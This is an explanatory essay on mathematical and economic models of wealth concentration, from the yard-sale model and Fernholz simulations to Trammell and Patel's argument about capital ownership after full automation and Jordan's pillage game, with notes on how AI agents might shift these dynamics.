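Russia's managers paid less for their shares than the public did and often knew more about the firms, so it is no surprise that they came out ahead. But an equal distribution of wealth can also break down when nobody has any advantage at all. The simplest demonstration is the yard-sale model, which the physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced in 2002 and the science writer Brian Hayes named later that year. It is a short procedure:

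1. Give everyone the same wealth.
2. Pick two people at random.
3. Set the stake at a fixed fraction f of the poorer person's wealth.
4. Flip a fair coin. The winner takes the stake from the other person.
5. Go back to step 2.

The coin flip represents pricing mistakes. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) explains that people who trade with incomplete information may pay too much or too little. If a lamp worth 30 sells for 35, the buyer loses 5 to the seller. The stake depends on the poorer person's wealth because most people risk only a small part of what they own on any one deal. Everyone in the model is equally good at spotting a bargain, yet after enough trades one person owns nearly everything.

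### Four trades between Ana and Ben

Let f be 0.2, and let Ana and Ben start with 100 each.

| Trade | Stake | Winner | Ana has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | Ben | 80.00 | 120.00 |
| 2 | 16.00 | Ana | 96.00 | 104.00 |
| 3 | 19.20 | Ben | 76.80 | 123.20 |
| 4 | 15.36 | Ana | 92.16 | 107.84 |

Each has won twice, but Ana is almost 8 poorer. A loss multiplies her wealth by 0.8 and a win multiplies it by 1.2, so one loss and one win leave her with 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of what she had. If she had won the first trade, Ben would have become poorer in the same way.

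Ana's average gain in money is zero on every trade. But because her wins and losses multiply her wealth, the average change in its logarithm is a better guide to what will typically happen to her. While she is the poorer party, that change is

½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − f) = ½ ln(1 − f²)

per trade. For f = 0.2 this is about −0.02, a typical loss of 2%. Ben's figure is also negative but closer to zero, since the same stake is a smaller part of his wealth.

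Suppose Ana starts with a wealth of 100 and makes 100 trades with people much richer than she is. If she wins half of them, she ends with 13. She needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. Her average wealth over all possible outcomes is still 100, because in a few very lucky runs she makes thousands.

Catching up also gets harder as the gap grows. If Ana has 96 and Ben has 104, she can overtake him with a single win. If she has 20 and he has 180, she needs at least nine wins, and the chance of winning nine in a row is 1 in 512.

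A poorer trader may lose out even on slightly favourable terms. In *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, published in Scientific American, Tufts University mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a casino game in which a player wins 20% of her money on heads and loses 17% on tails. She gains on average, but five wins and five losses turn $100 into $98.02. If the poorer person gets these terms in every trade, one person still ends up with practically everything. If the win were 21%, her typical wealth would grow, because 1.21 × 0.83 is just above 1.

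This is a problem for the hope that equally good AI agents would keep economic power balanced. Such agents would remove the kind of advantage that the stronger model had in Project Deal, but in the yard-sale model wealth concentrates even when neither trader has an advantage.

### What mathematicians have proved

Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014), in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*, proved that in a very large population the Gini coefficient never falls and tends towards 1. Christophe Chorro found a shorter argument for any finite number of people, which Börgers and Greengard set out. Each trade leaves everyone's expected wealth unchanged, and nobody's wealth can fall below zero or exceed the total. A standard theorem implies that each person's wealth must then eventually settle down. But if two people both own something, they will keep trading and their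 wealth will keep changing, so wealth can settle only when one person has everything.

A person's chance of ending up with all the wealth equals the share they started with. Five people who start with equal wealth have a 20% chance each, while someone who starts with 60% of the total has a 60% chance. Staking a smaller fraction of one's wealth doesn't change these odds.

A more conventional economic model has a similar outcome. *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz and Fernholz, 2014) models households that live forever, earn the same wages and are equally skilled and patient. Each puts some of its money into its own risky investment, such as a family business, and cannot insure or share the risk. The households differ only in luck. Yet without redistribution, the richest household's share of all wealth, averaged over time, tends towards 100%.

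How quickly wealth concentrates depends on how much a household's wealth changes by chance in a typical year. Fernholz and Fernholz simulated a million households that all started with equal wealth.

| Typical yearly swing in wealth | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|
| 5% | Just under 25% after 1,000 years |
| 10% | About half after 500 years, nearly 80% after 1,000 |
| 20% | About 70% after 200 years, practically everything within 600 |

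With the benchmark swing of 10%, the simulated economy takes about 300 years to become as unequal as the United States was in 2001. Luck of this kind therefore concentrates wealth far more slowly than the insiders' advantages did in Russia.

The richest household also changes over time. In one simulation with 20% swings, a single household held practically all the wealth after just over 1,000 years, but about 500 years later the richest household had less than 20% of it. The simulation may overstate this turnover, since a real family that owned almost everything could use its wealth to stop others from overtaking it.

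### A flat wealth tax, shared equally

Now suppose that after each round of trades everyone pays 1% of their wealth into a pot and receives an equal share of it. If average wealth is 100, someone who owns 1,000 pays 10 and gets back 1, while someone who owns nothing gets 1. Nobody can finish a round with less than 1, so nobody can own everything. The same argument works for any tax rate above zero.

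The tax produces a stable distribution because it pulls people toward the average more strongly the further they are from it. Say Ana makes one trade per round and is always the poorer party. At a wealth of 80 she typically loses 1.60 through trading and gains 0.20 from the tax, so she tends to get poorer. At 10 she loses 0.20 and gains 0.90, so she tends to get richer. The two effects balance at a wealth of roughly 33. People still move up and down, but the distribution keeps its shape.

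Rich people also tend to get cheaper loans and better advice. Boghosian and his co-workers represent this by biasing the coin toss towards the richer trader, by an amount that grows with the gap in wealth. Very low taxes are then no longer enough to prevent an oligarchy. If the strength of the advantage, ζ, is greater than the tax rate, χ, a vanishingly small part of the population ends up with a fraction 1 − χ/ζ of all wealth. With χ at 0.04 and ζ at 0.05, that fraction is 20%. Better AI agents for the rich would raise ζ, possibly above a tax rate that had been high enough to prevent an oligarchy.

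Boghosian suggests that former Soviet republics crossed this threshold after 1991, as privatisation made wealth more of an advantage and governments cut redistribution. This may be part of the explanation, but Russian insiders got much of their lead from the first allotment of shares rather than from a long series of trades.

### How well the model fits real wealth

*The Affine Wealth Model* (Li, Boghosian and Li, 2016) compared several versions of the yard-sale model with American survey data, supplemented with the Forbes list of the 400 richest people. The actual Gini coefficient for 2013 was 0.855. The version with only a tax gave 0.839, which is close for a model with one adjustable number. The full version, which adds an advantage for the wealthy and lets people fall into debt, has three adjustable numbers and gave 0.856. Over ten surveys between 1989 and 2016, the full version's curve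 for the whole distribution differed from the data by less than 0.16% on average. In every survey, the best fit had an oligarchy holding between 22% and 32% of the country's wealth.

The fit is remarkably good, but other processes can produce the same curve, so it doesn't show that anything like coin flips produced the distribution. The economist Gabriel Zucman told The Pudding (2022) that the yard-sale model seems relevant "as a simple statistical model", which is about as much as the fit supports. The oligarchy is also hard to find in real life. The Forbes 400 owned only about 3% of American household wealth in 2016, so a group with 30% would have to include hundreds of thousands of households.

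Li and colleagues also assume that the distribution had time to settle under each year's conditions. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, dropped this assumption and fitted a simpler model to American data from 1917 to 2012. They found that redistribution was positive until the 1980s and then became negative, meaning that on balance wealth flowed from poorer people to richer ones. Even the earlier positive rates were too low to stabilize the distribution in any useful length of time, so a tax that guarantees stability in theory can still take generations to produce it.

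### Growth, insurance and wages

Real trade usually benefits both sides, because each values what it gets more than what it gives up. The yard-sale model leaves out this gain and all production. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) quotes a 2006 objection by Mauro Gallegati and three other economists that models of pure exchange can't realistically describe how a capitalist economy generates income.

Adding growth doesn't necessarily change the outcome, however. *Simulation of a generalized asset exchange model with economic growth* (Liu, Lubbers and colleagues, 2021) tests different ways of dividing new wealth created after each round. Suppose Ben has 900, Ana has 100 and there is 50 of new wealth. If they share it in proportion to what they own, he gets 45 and she gets 5. He is still nine times as rich, and concentration continues as in the original model. If they share it in proportion to the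 square roots of their wealth, she gets 12.50. Under rules like this, which give poorer people more than a proportional share, the distribution becomes stable and everyone gains from growth.

Kohlrausch and Gonçalves (2026), in *Does a rising tide lift all boats?*, let growth vary randomly from person to person and found that growth helped the poorest only when the coin strongly favoured the poorer trader. Villafañe, Giordano and Laguna (2025), in *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies*, also found that tilting trades towards the poorer party reduced inequality more than spreading the growth. Minimum wages and consumer protection laws tilt some real trades this way.

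Insurance and diversification bear more directly on the Fernholz result. A household that spreads its money over thousands of companies has little investment luck of its own. But many of the richest people don't diversify this way. Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011), in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, point out that entrepreneurs keep more of their money in their own companies than economic models commonly assume.

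Wages are probably the most important thing missing from the yard-sale model. Suppose two children will each earn wages worth 1 million over their lives, and one inherits 100,000 while the other inherits 100 million. The wages make the first child eleven times as rich and the second only 1% richer. Fernholz and Fernholz show that this effect can keep the distribution stable in a version of their model where parents leave money to their children, as long as parents don't care too much about leaving large bequests. Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2015), in *The wealth distribution in Bewley economies with capital income risk*, also find a stable distribution under fairly general conditions, although it includes some enormous fortunes.

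### Full automation and similar agents

In a related model from Fernholz (2016), *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth*, inequality depends only on how exposed households are to their own investment luck and how strongly their wealth tends back towards the average. AI could reduce both that exposure and that tendency.

Full automation would weaken the pull towards the average by eliminating wages. Without labour income, the version with bequests is as unstable as the original. An equal dividend could replace wages, since it also adds proportionally more to a small fortune than to a large one, but only while somebody keeps paying it. Growth would not have the same equalising effect if it all went to owners in proportion to their capital.

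But luck might matter much less. An AI agent could spread a bus driver's savings over thousands of assets at almost no cost, and might find ways to insure risks that no company covers today. If the yearly swing in the Fernholz model fell from 10% to 1%, the richest 1% would have only about 2% of all wealth after 1,000 years, instead of nearly 80%. Agents could also make fewer pricing mistakes. Reducing f from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the poorer trader's typical loss per trade about a hundred times smaller, though trading a hundred times as often would cancel the improvement.

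If similar agents managed all the world's money, returns might become nearly equal, because the agents would tend to notice the same opportunities and invest in the best ones until those paid no more than the rest. Luck would then no longer widen the gaps in wealth, but nobody could catch up either. If the average American in the top tenth and the average American in the bottom half both earned 5% a year and reinvested all of it, the first would still be roughly 130 times as rich as the second a century later.

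The gap could also widen before returns became equal. At first, agents would try many untested ideas with very different results. People whose agents started early or guessed well could build a large lead, which equal returns would then preserve.

Meanwhile, companies might merge into a few giants. Because an AI agent can copy itself to run each new division, the fastest-growing company could keep buying the others. In the extreme case, everyone would own shares in the same conglomerate and earn the same rate of return, but its largest shareholders would control the whole economy. Even with equal returns, the ratio of 130 would stay constant only if rich and poor reinvested the same proportion of their income, and "Capital in the 22nd Century" predicts that the rich will save more.

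## "Capital in the 22nd Century" and ownership after full automation

If every investor had an equally good AI adviser, luck would matter much less, but wealth could still concentrate because some people save a larger share of their income. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that after full automation only redistribution would reliably stop such differences from compounding. Without it, nearly everything would eventually belong to the biggest savers among the people who are richest when machines take over the work, or among their heirs.

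The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, start from the French economist Thomas Piketty. In 2013, Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing until wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned more on each dollar than smaller ones, partly because they could hire better managers. Trammell and Patel think Piketty's argument was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

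### Why accumulation used to limit itself

Ten carpenters with two hammers gain a lot from a third. Once each carpenter has a hammer, an eleventh adds almost nothing, so anyone who rents out hammers has to charge less. Carpenters are now scarce relative to hammers and can ask for higher wages. In the same way, when rich people accumulated capital, they lowered the return on it and raised other people's pay.

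How strongly this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, σ. If each worker has m times as many machines, the rent on a machine falls relative to the wage by a factor of m^(1/σ). Total capital income therefore changes, relative to total wages, by a factor of

m × m^(−1/σ) = m^(1 − 1/σ)

This is below 1 when σ is below 1, and above 1 when σ is above 1. Starting from a capital share of 40%, the results are very different:

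| Elasticity σ | Capital share after capital per worker doubles | After it grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 49% | 95% |

Most evidence suggests that past economies belong in the upper part of the table. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that, at least in the United States, capital doesn't easily replace labour. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, despite a huge increase in capital per worker, though it has risen recently, to as much as 44% in American non-farm business. If machines could already have multiplied without workers, each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

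### What changes when machines do the work

If robots can do carpentry and also build more robots, their usefulness isn't limited by the number of human carpenters. Additional robots stay useful however many there already are, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100%. Wages could still rise in the meantime, as long as output rose much faster.

After full automation, the distribution of income would depend on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

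Even a starting Gini of 0.75 may be too low. The survey data used to test the yard-sale model gave a wealth Gini of 0.855 for 2013. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, reports that the richest 0.1% of US households hold 15% of the country's wealth (Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

People also own different kinds of capital. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, and a modest house in Kansas City isn't useful to a robot factory. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both sources of value to matter less. Company shares should do much better, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the bottom half own 1%. The Gini coefficient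 for these shares is probably well above 0.9.

### How small differences in saving compound

Suppose Ana and Ben each own machines worth 100, which return 30% a year after depreciation. Ben reinvests 90% of his income and Ana reinvests 80%, so his wealth grows by 27% a year and hers by 24%. After t years, his share of their joint wealth is

1.27^t ÷ (1.27^t + 1.24^t)

which is about 67% after 30 years and 92% after 100.

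Ana saves four-fifths of her income, and for about 29 years she spends more than Ben does. After 30 years she is over 600 times as rich as when she started. But Ben will outbid her if they both want the same land, or a company they both depend on. High returns make his lead grow faster. At 5% a year, the same habits would give him only 62% of their combined wealth after a century.

Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both reinvested 90% but Ana earned 25% and Ben 30%, Ben would own about 75% after 30 years. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning somewhat higher returns, because many fast-growing companies are private and sell shares only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. One reason is that more of a firm's value now lies in things like unpublished technology, which large investors can pay experts to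 examine and small investors can't. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would also have little reason to pay for a stock-market listing to reach everyone else's savings.

Trammell later sounded less worried about private markets. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said that private companies make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list their shares before long. He still expected people who never tire of accumulating capital to save more and end up with most of the wealth.

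Such people have always existed, but their fortunes rarely came to dominate the economy because heirs squandered them and foundations gave them away. After full automation, a family that squandered its capital could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more people to tie up their fortunes in trusts that limit what heirs can spend. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but with a 30% return they would still grow by 25%.

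### Would people still pay other people?

The labour share could stay high if people went on wanting things that only people can provide. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild preference of this sort could be enough. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human-made ones, such as concerts, and let a person's satisfaction be

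u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can contribute up to 10 units of satisfaction and concerts only 1, but prices depend on how much satisfaction one more good or concert adds. If L stays at 1, machine-made goods take 91% of people's spending when K is 1, 48% when K is 5 and 1% when K is 10. At that point people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them, and nearly all their money goes to the musicians.

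The economist Garett Jones takes this to its extreme in a thought experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026). In the first version, labour stays essential as long as the economy serves people, so an astronomical increase in capital shrinks capital's share to zero. In the second, AI replaces labour completely, but capital becomes as abundant as air and therefore free. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the second version in *Dos Capital*, arguing that if machines are free and can perfectly replace workers, the price of labour must be zero too.

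Some evidence suggests that people value human work for its own sake. Alex Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI print didn't change. A preference that depends on rarity may support some artists very well without supporting most workers.

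Trammell still thinks the labour share will probably approach zero. Natural beaches and historical artefacts are scarce too, and people could spend their money on those instead of concerts. Armies compete with each other, so they may always want more machines. Some people will find endless uses for capital, such as extending their lives or creating happy artificial minds. Human services also take up the customer's time, and someone with a much better automated taxi might not ride with a human driver even for free.

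New products also matter. Trammell suggested to Patel that a Mongolian long ago might have expected people to tire of yurts and yoghurt and spend all their extra wealth on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy. Trammell's central prediction is that they will keep doing so, but he says it could go either way.

### Albrecht's three scenarios

A rising capital share is much easier to explain than one that reaches 100%. Albrecht (2026) makes this point in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* by looking at the supply of capital as well as the demand for it. Savers will pay for another machine only if its return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. If the return on new machines falls below that total, accumulation stops.

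| Scenario | Can capital easily replace labour? | Does accumulation stop? | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: historical | No | Yes | Stable at about 30% to 40% |
| B: transition | Yes | Yes, but later | Perhaps 50% to 80% |
| C: zero-labour endpoint | Yes | Never | Tends to 100% |

Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, Scenario C requires returns to stay above the threshold forever, no matter how many machines there are. A shortage of land or energy could prevent that. So could technical progress, because next year's model makes this year's less valuable. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3% for waiting, the hardware has to earn 33% of its value a year. A 30% return after depreciation, as in the example with Ana and Ben, would require it to earn 60%.

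Mowshowitz thinks Albrecht misses the point, because Trammell and Patel describe a world where machines have already replaced labour. But an economy might spend decades in Scenario B before reaching that world, or never reach it.

Income could still be highly concentrated in Scenario B. If capital's share settled at 75% and people owned capital as unequally as they now own public shares, the richest tenth of households would receive about 70% of national income, before counting their wages. Ownership could also become more concentrated while the capital share stayed the same. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient people would end up with all the capital in an economy much like the one Albrecht describes, and the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. The others would still have their wages, and workers such as nurses could still strike even if they owned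 no capital, which is a big difference from Scenario C.

### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel want a high and progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would pay for it, as long as people still work. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4% after tax and depreciation. If the government takes half of all capital income, a machine has to earn 8% before tax to be worth building. Investors stop building machines that would earn between 4% and 8%. Workers then have less equipment to work with, so their wages fall, while the owners of the remaining machines still get 4% after tax.

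In this simple case, workers lose even if the government gives them all the tax revenue, because the machines that firms do without because of the tax would have produced more than they cost. The loss is greater when machines can easily replace people, since firms then cut back more sharply when machines become more expensive. If all countries charged the same tax, owners couldn't escape it by moving abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

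The argument is strong if the aim is to raise workers' incomes, but weaker if the aim is to balance power. If the tax halved the number of machines, the owners' total income after tax would halve too. Workers could end up somewhat poorer, but owners would be much less rich. Albrecht also assumes that savers always demand the same return. He treats this as a useful benchmark that could be wrong.

Albrecht extends the objection to Scenario C, where it seems too strong. A tax can't lower wages much when they are already close to zero, and people who own nothing would gain from any revenue it raised. This is roughly why Korinek and Lockwood would save taxes on computing power and robots for a late stage of automation.

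### A frozen order of wealth

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), had already argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI could further entrench existing powers. If AI also replaces entrepreneurs, nobody can get rich by working or by starting a company. If everyone has equally good investment advice, whoever is rich when AI takes over the work stays rich, and so do their descendants. Trammell and Patel make a harsher prediction, that the wealth gaps also widen. Laine worries less about those gaps than about society having fewer reasons to care about people.

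Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives eight reasons to doubt that the distribution of wealth would become permanent. For example, AI might kill everyone or make property meaningless. People might spread across a galaxy with 400 billion stars, far more than the world's 3,000 or so billionaires could use. They might also live in virtual worlds where each of them can be the richest.

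Large families could also break up large fortunes. In the saving example, Ben is about twice as rich as Ana after 30 years. If he has four children and she has two, each of the six inherits almost the same amount. Alexander doubts that this would matter much overall, because some rich families would keep their fortunes whole.

He also suggests that the largest gaps could be between generations. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year and, during a brief boom, investments grow a thousandfold in a single year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later. People born after the boom would never catch up with those who lived through it, even if they received the same yearly payment.

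The reason most relevant to a balance of power is that governments might step in, which Alexander considers pretty likely. Voters may tolerate great fortunes while capitalism drives growth, but could lose patience with immortal plutocrats who do no work. Governments would then be using redistribution to keep the order from becoming permanent, which supports Trammell and Patel's claim that redistribution is necessary.

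Alexander was more dismissive in January 2026. His Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes rule by oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty, and argues that people would be fine even there because some of the rich would share. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. A tenth of a galaxy would support people generously, but they would have nothing they could withhold from the donor as leverage.

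Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but finds the assumptions hard to believe. Human property rights would have to survive once machines are smarter than their owners, and humans would have to remain the main owners. If AI systems can own property, the wealth of those instructed to maximise returns could outgrow Ben's as easily as his outgrows Ana's.

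He also asks why anyone with a million dollars and a nice apartment should mind that somebody else owns the Andromeda galaxy. He thinks the best answer is that enough wealth soon becomes power.

### Remedies and capital flight

In the saving example, a tax that took 3% of Ben's wealth each year and nothing from Ana's would make both fortunes grow at 24%. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because growth would come mainly from reinvestment. They still think the tax would be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. Trammell later told Patel that the right way to give everyone shares would probably be to buy them with revenue from a broad-based tax, rather than seize the stock of one well-known company. Senator Sanders's bill is close to the kind of seizure Trammell hopes to avoid.

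A tax on large inheritances, with top-ups for small ones, would probably do less to discourage saving. People tend to care more about their own spending than their heirs', and about half of what they leave behind is money they would have used if they had lived longer. Taking about half of Ben's estate every 30 years would keep his family level with Ana's. But the tax would collect nothing from people who never die, and Mowshowitz doesn't expect the very rich to die in such a future.

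Governments could also make rich people spend more. Ben spends 3% of his wealth a year and Ana spends 6%, so a legal minimum of 6% would stop him from pulling ahead. Trammell and Patel suggest that a maximum might be necessary too, to stop the poorest people from using up the assets they will always depend on. Mowshowitz expects a minimum to cause huge waste. A minimum could also make the imbalance of power worse, because Ben could meet it by paying for election campaigns.

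Capital flight weakens all of these, since a country that taxes capital heavily may lose it. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. She can't move her factories, but she can build all her new ones in the other country. Doubling her capital there takes around a decade at a return of 5% a year, but only one year at 100%. She can also move faster if her machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, because she can put the replacements anywhere. Robot factories wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so they could go to nearly empty countries, international waters or space.

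A tax on land avoids capital flight, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for no more than about 5% of income worldwide. A tax on them can't raise more than that, which is too little to limit fortunes made from machines.

Governments could agree on a common tax and punish countries that undercut it. In 2010 the United States ended Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments from America to banks that hid American customers. This threat worked because a tax haven's economy stays small when output depends on workers. With full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

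Mowshowitz is less pessimistic about enforcement, at least on Earth. Countries already use capital controls, and the major powers can force smaller ones to cooperate. He doubts that voters would still control the major powers after losing their economic and military importance.

### Why equal payments don't spread ownership

Trammell and Patel consider a flat tax on consumption, with equal payments to everyone. The tax itself wouldn't discourage saving in their model because it makes spending equally expensive in every year. They conclude that if large investors earn higher returns, the policy would slow the concentration of capital, but one group would still end up with all of it. The tax takes the same proportion of everyone's spending, so it doesn't cancel the advantage of the rich. People who expect a payment that grows with the economy also have little reason to save, especially if small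 savings earn lower returns than large fortunes.

In the yard-sale model, by contrast, a flat wealth tax with equal payments did stop one person from getting everything. This is because nobody in that model spends anything, so each payment adds to the recipient's wealth. Suppose Ana and Ben each put 1% of their wealth into a pot every year and split the pot equally. Ben's share of their combined wealth levels off at about 86% if they both invest their halves, but continues towards 100% at almost the same rate as before if they both spend them.

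Equal payments could therefore give everyone a good income while ownership became increasingly concentrated. Trammell and Patel say the tax must take a higher percentage of larger fortunes to prevent this concentration.

### Does a balance need permanent redistribution?

If people can freely invest, sell and bequeath their capital and wages no longer matter, a balance almost certainly needs permanent redistribution. Ana and Ben started with the same wealth and opportunities, and he never took advantage of her. A single redistribution after 100 years would make them equal again, but their habits would make their wealth diverge just as fast as before. They need a correction of only three percentage points a year, but somebody must be able to collect it from Ben every year, even after he owns most of the economy.

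Trammell and Patel think a democracy could do this if it survived. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large fortunes as a reward for hard work, and ordinary citizens might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction. If Trammell is wrong about human-made goods, or if the economy stays in Scenario B, wages would also help.

The alternatives are permanent limits on private ownership. One is Roemer's ban on selling shares for cash. Another is for the state to own all capital, let AI managers compete to run it, and divide the income equally. Trammell and Patel see little reason to keep private ownership in an automated economy except that it can spread power more widely.

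A public fund could keep its share of the economy without taking anything more from private owners, but only if it saved as large a share of its returns as they do. With a 30% return, a fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would grow by 25%. If it started out as large as Ben's fortune, it would have about 17% of their joint wealth after a century. To keep up with him, it could pay out no more than 3%, even if voters wanted more. That limit might need constitutional protection, which the principal of Alaska's fund already has.

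## The pillage game, in which wealth can be used to take wealth

A constitution protects a public fund only while the people strong enough to ignore it choose to obey it. In *Pillage and property*, the economist James Jordan (2006) asked which divisions of wealth would last if property were protected only by its owners' strength. In his model, any group can always take wealth from a weaker group, at no cost. Strength can depend on several things, but the most relevant case here is when a group's strength is its total wealth, since money can buy soldiers, lawyers and computing power.

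### Who can rob whom

Suppose Ana has 40, Ben has 35 and Chioma has 25. Ben and Chioma together have 60, so they can take Ana's 40 and share it. Ana can also take Chioma's 25 on her own, because she has more than Chioma, and Ben, who neither gains nor loses, stays out of it. In general, a group can change the division if every member gains and the group owns strictly more than the losers own combined.

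Under this rule, nobody can rob anybody if one person owns everything or if two people own half each. Every other division allows some robbery. But even when robbery is possible, it may not be worthwhile, because somebody might rob the robbers next.

Jordan therefore used a less strict standard, the stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944. A stable set is a collection of divisions of wealth in which no single robbery leads from one division to another, and some robbery leads into the collection from every division outside it. People may still be robbed under a division in the stable set, but only in ways that lead to a division that doesn't last.

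### Three people and four people

In the pillage game, equality among three people isn't stable. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chioma have 100 each. Ben and Chioma have 200 between them, so they can take Ana's 100 and end up with 150 each. Neither can then rob the other, because their wealth is equal, and Ana has nothing left to fight with.

If David joins with 100 as well, Ana, Ben and Chioma could rob him and have 133 each. But they would then be three equals again, and two of them could rob the third. All three would gain only if the robbery led to a lasting division that gave each of them more than 100. No such division exists, so the equal division among four lasts.

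*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) restates Jordan's theorem, which covers any number of people. Under the theorem, there is exactly one stable set, and it contains every division in which each person's share of the total is zero or a power of one half (everything, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on). The three robbers would each need at least 200 to be better off, which is impossible with a total of 400.

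A short argument shows why no robbery leads from one of these divisions to another. The permitted shares double at each step, so anyone who moves up to a larger one must at least double what she had. The winners as a group therefore gain at least as much as they owned before, and they can only get it from the losers:

winners' wealth ≤ winners' gain = losers' loss ≤ losers' wealth

But a group can rob only people who own less than it does, so the move was never possible.

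Exact equality is therefore stable only if the number of people is a power of two. But for any number of people, there is a stable division in which everyone owns something and nobody owns more than twice as much as anyone else. With five people, for example, three would own a quarter of the wealth each and two would own an eighth each. With eight billion, about 590 million people would each own twice as much as each of the rest. A balance of power doesn't require exact equality, so this division would come quite close to one.

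Even a small transfer can upset such a balance. If David loses one unit to Ana, the four have 101, 100, 100 and 99. Ana and Ben now own 201 against 199, so they can take everything from the other two and end up with 200 each. One lucky trade in the yard-sale model could cause this. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), which adds production to the model, finds that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support all efficient divisions. For example, a workshop might have to stay with someone who runs it badly, because owning it would make its best manager strong enough to rob the others.

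### Foresight and trust among robbers

Suppose Ana has 200 and Ben and Chioma have 100 each. Ana has half the wealth and the others have a quarter each, so the division is in Jordan's stable set. Yet Ana can rob Ben, and once she has 300 she can rob Chioma too. If Chioma anticipates this and joins Ben at the start, they have 200 against Ana's 200 and the attack fails.

Jordan showed that his stable set also holds up when people look ahead, provided bystanders like Chioma take sides based on the final outcome they expect. *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2016) examines what happens if bystanders stay neutral until somebody robs them. When people can plan a series of robberies, the only stable divisions under the standard definition of far-sighted stability are those in which one person owns everything or two people own half each.

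Four owners with 100 each are vulnerable because Ana and Ben could together rob David and then Chioma, finishing with 200 each. But after the first robbery, Ana and Ben would have 150 each and Chioma would have 100. Ana could then rob Chioma alone, which would give her 250 against Ben's 150, and take Ben's wealth too. Ben could do the same to her. Dutta and Vohra show that if everyone expects such betrayals whenever they are profitable, the plan fails and the four keep their equal shares.

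Chioma and David are protected only because Ana and Ben can't trust each other, and AI agents might change that. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on AI futures with many centres of power, describes agents that can verify that a partner will keep its word by reading its code. The essay presents this as a way to help people cooperate, and all four could use it to commit to defending one another. But Ana and Ben could also use it to commit to splitting the loot evenly.

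### What makes a group strong

Which divisions of wealth survive also depends on the rule that converts wealth into strength. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) brings together results for several such rules.

| What determines a group's strength | Stable divisions among three people |
|---|---|
| Its total wealth | All to one; half each to two; a half and two quarters |
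| The sum of the square roots of its members' wealth | All to one; half each to two; two-thirds and two sixths |
| The wealth of its richest member | All to one; half each to two; a third each |
| Its size, with wealth deciding ties | Half each to two |

If a group is only as strong as its richest member, equality among any number of people survives, because ganging up gives no advantage. This rule might describe a conflict in which the single best AI system decides the outcome and weaker systems gain nothing by combining.

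When a group's power depends mostly on its size, a bare majority ends up with all the wealth. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) extends this result to any odd number of people, for stable sets that treat everyone alike. With five people, three own a third each and the other two have nothing.

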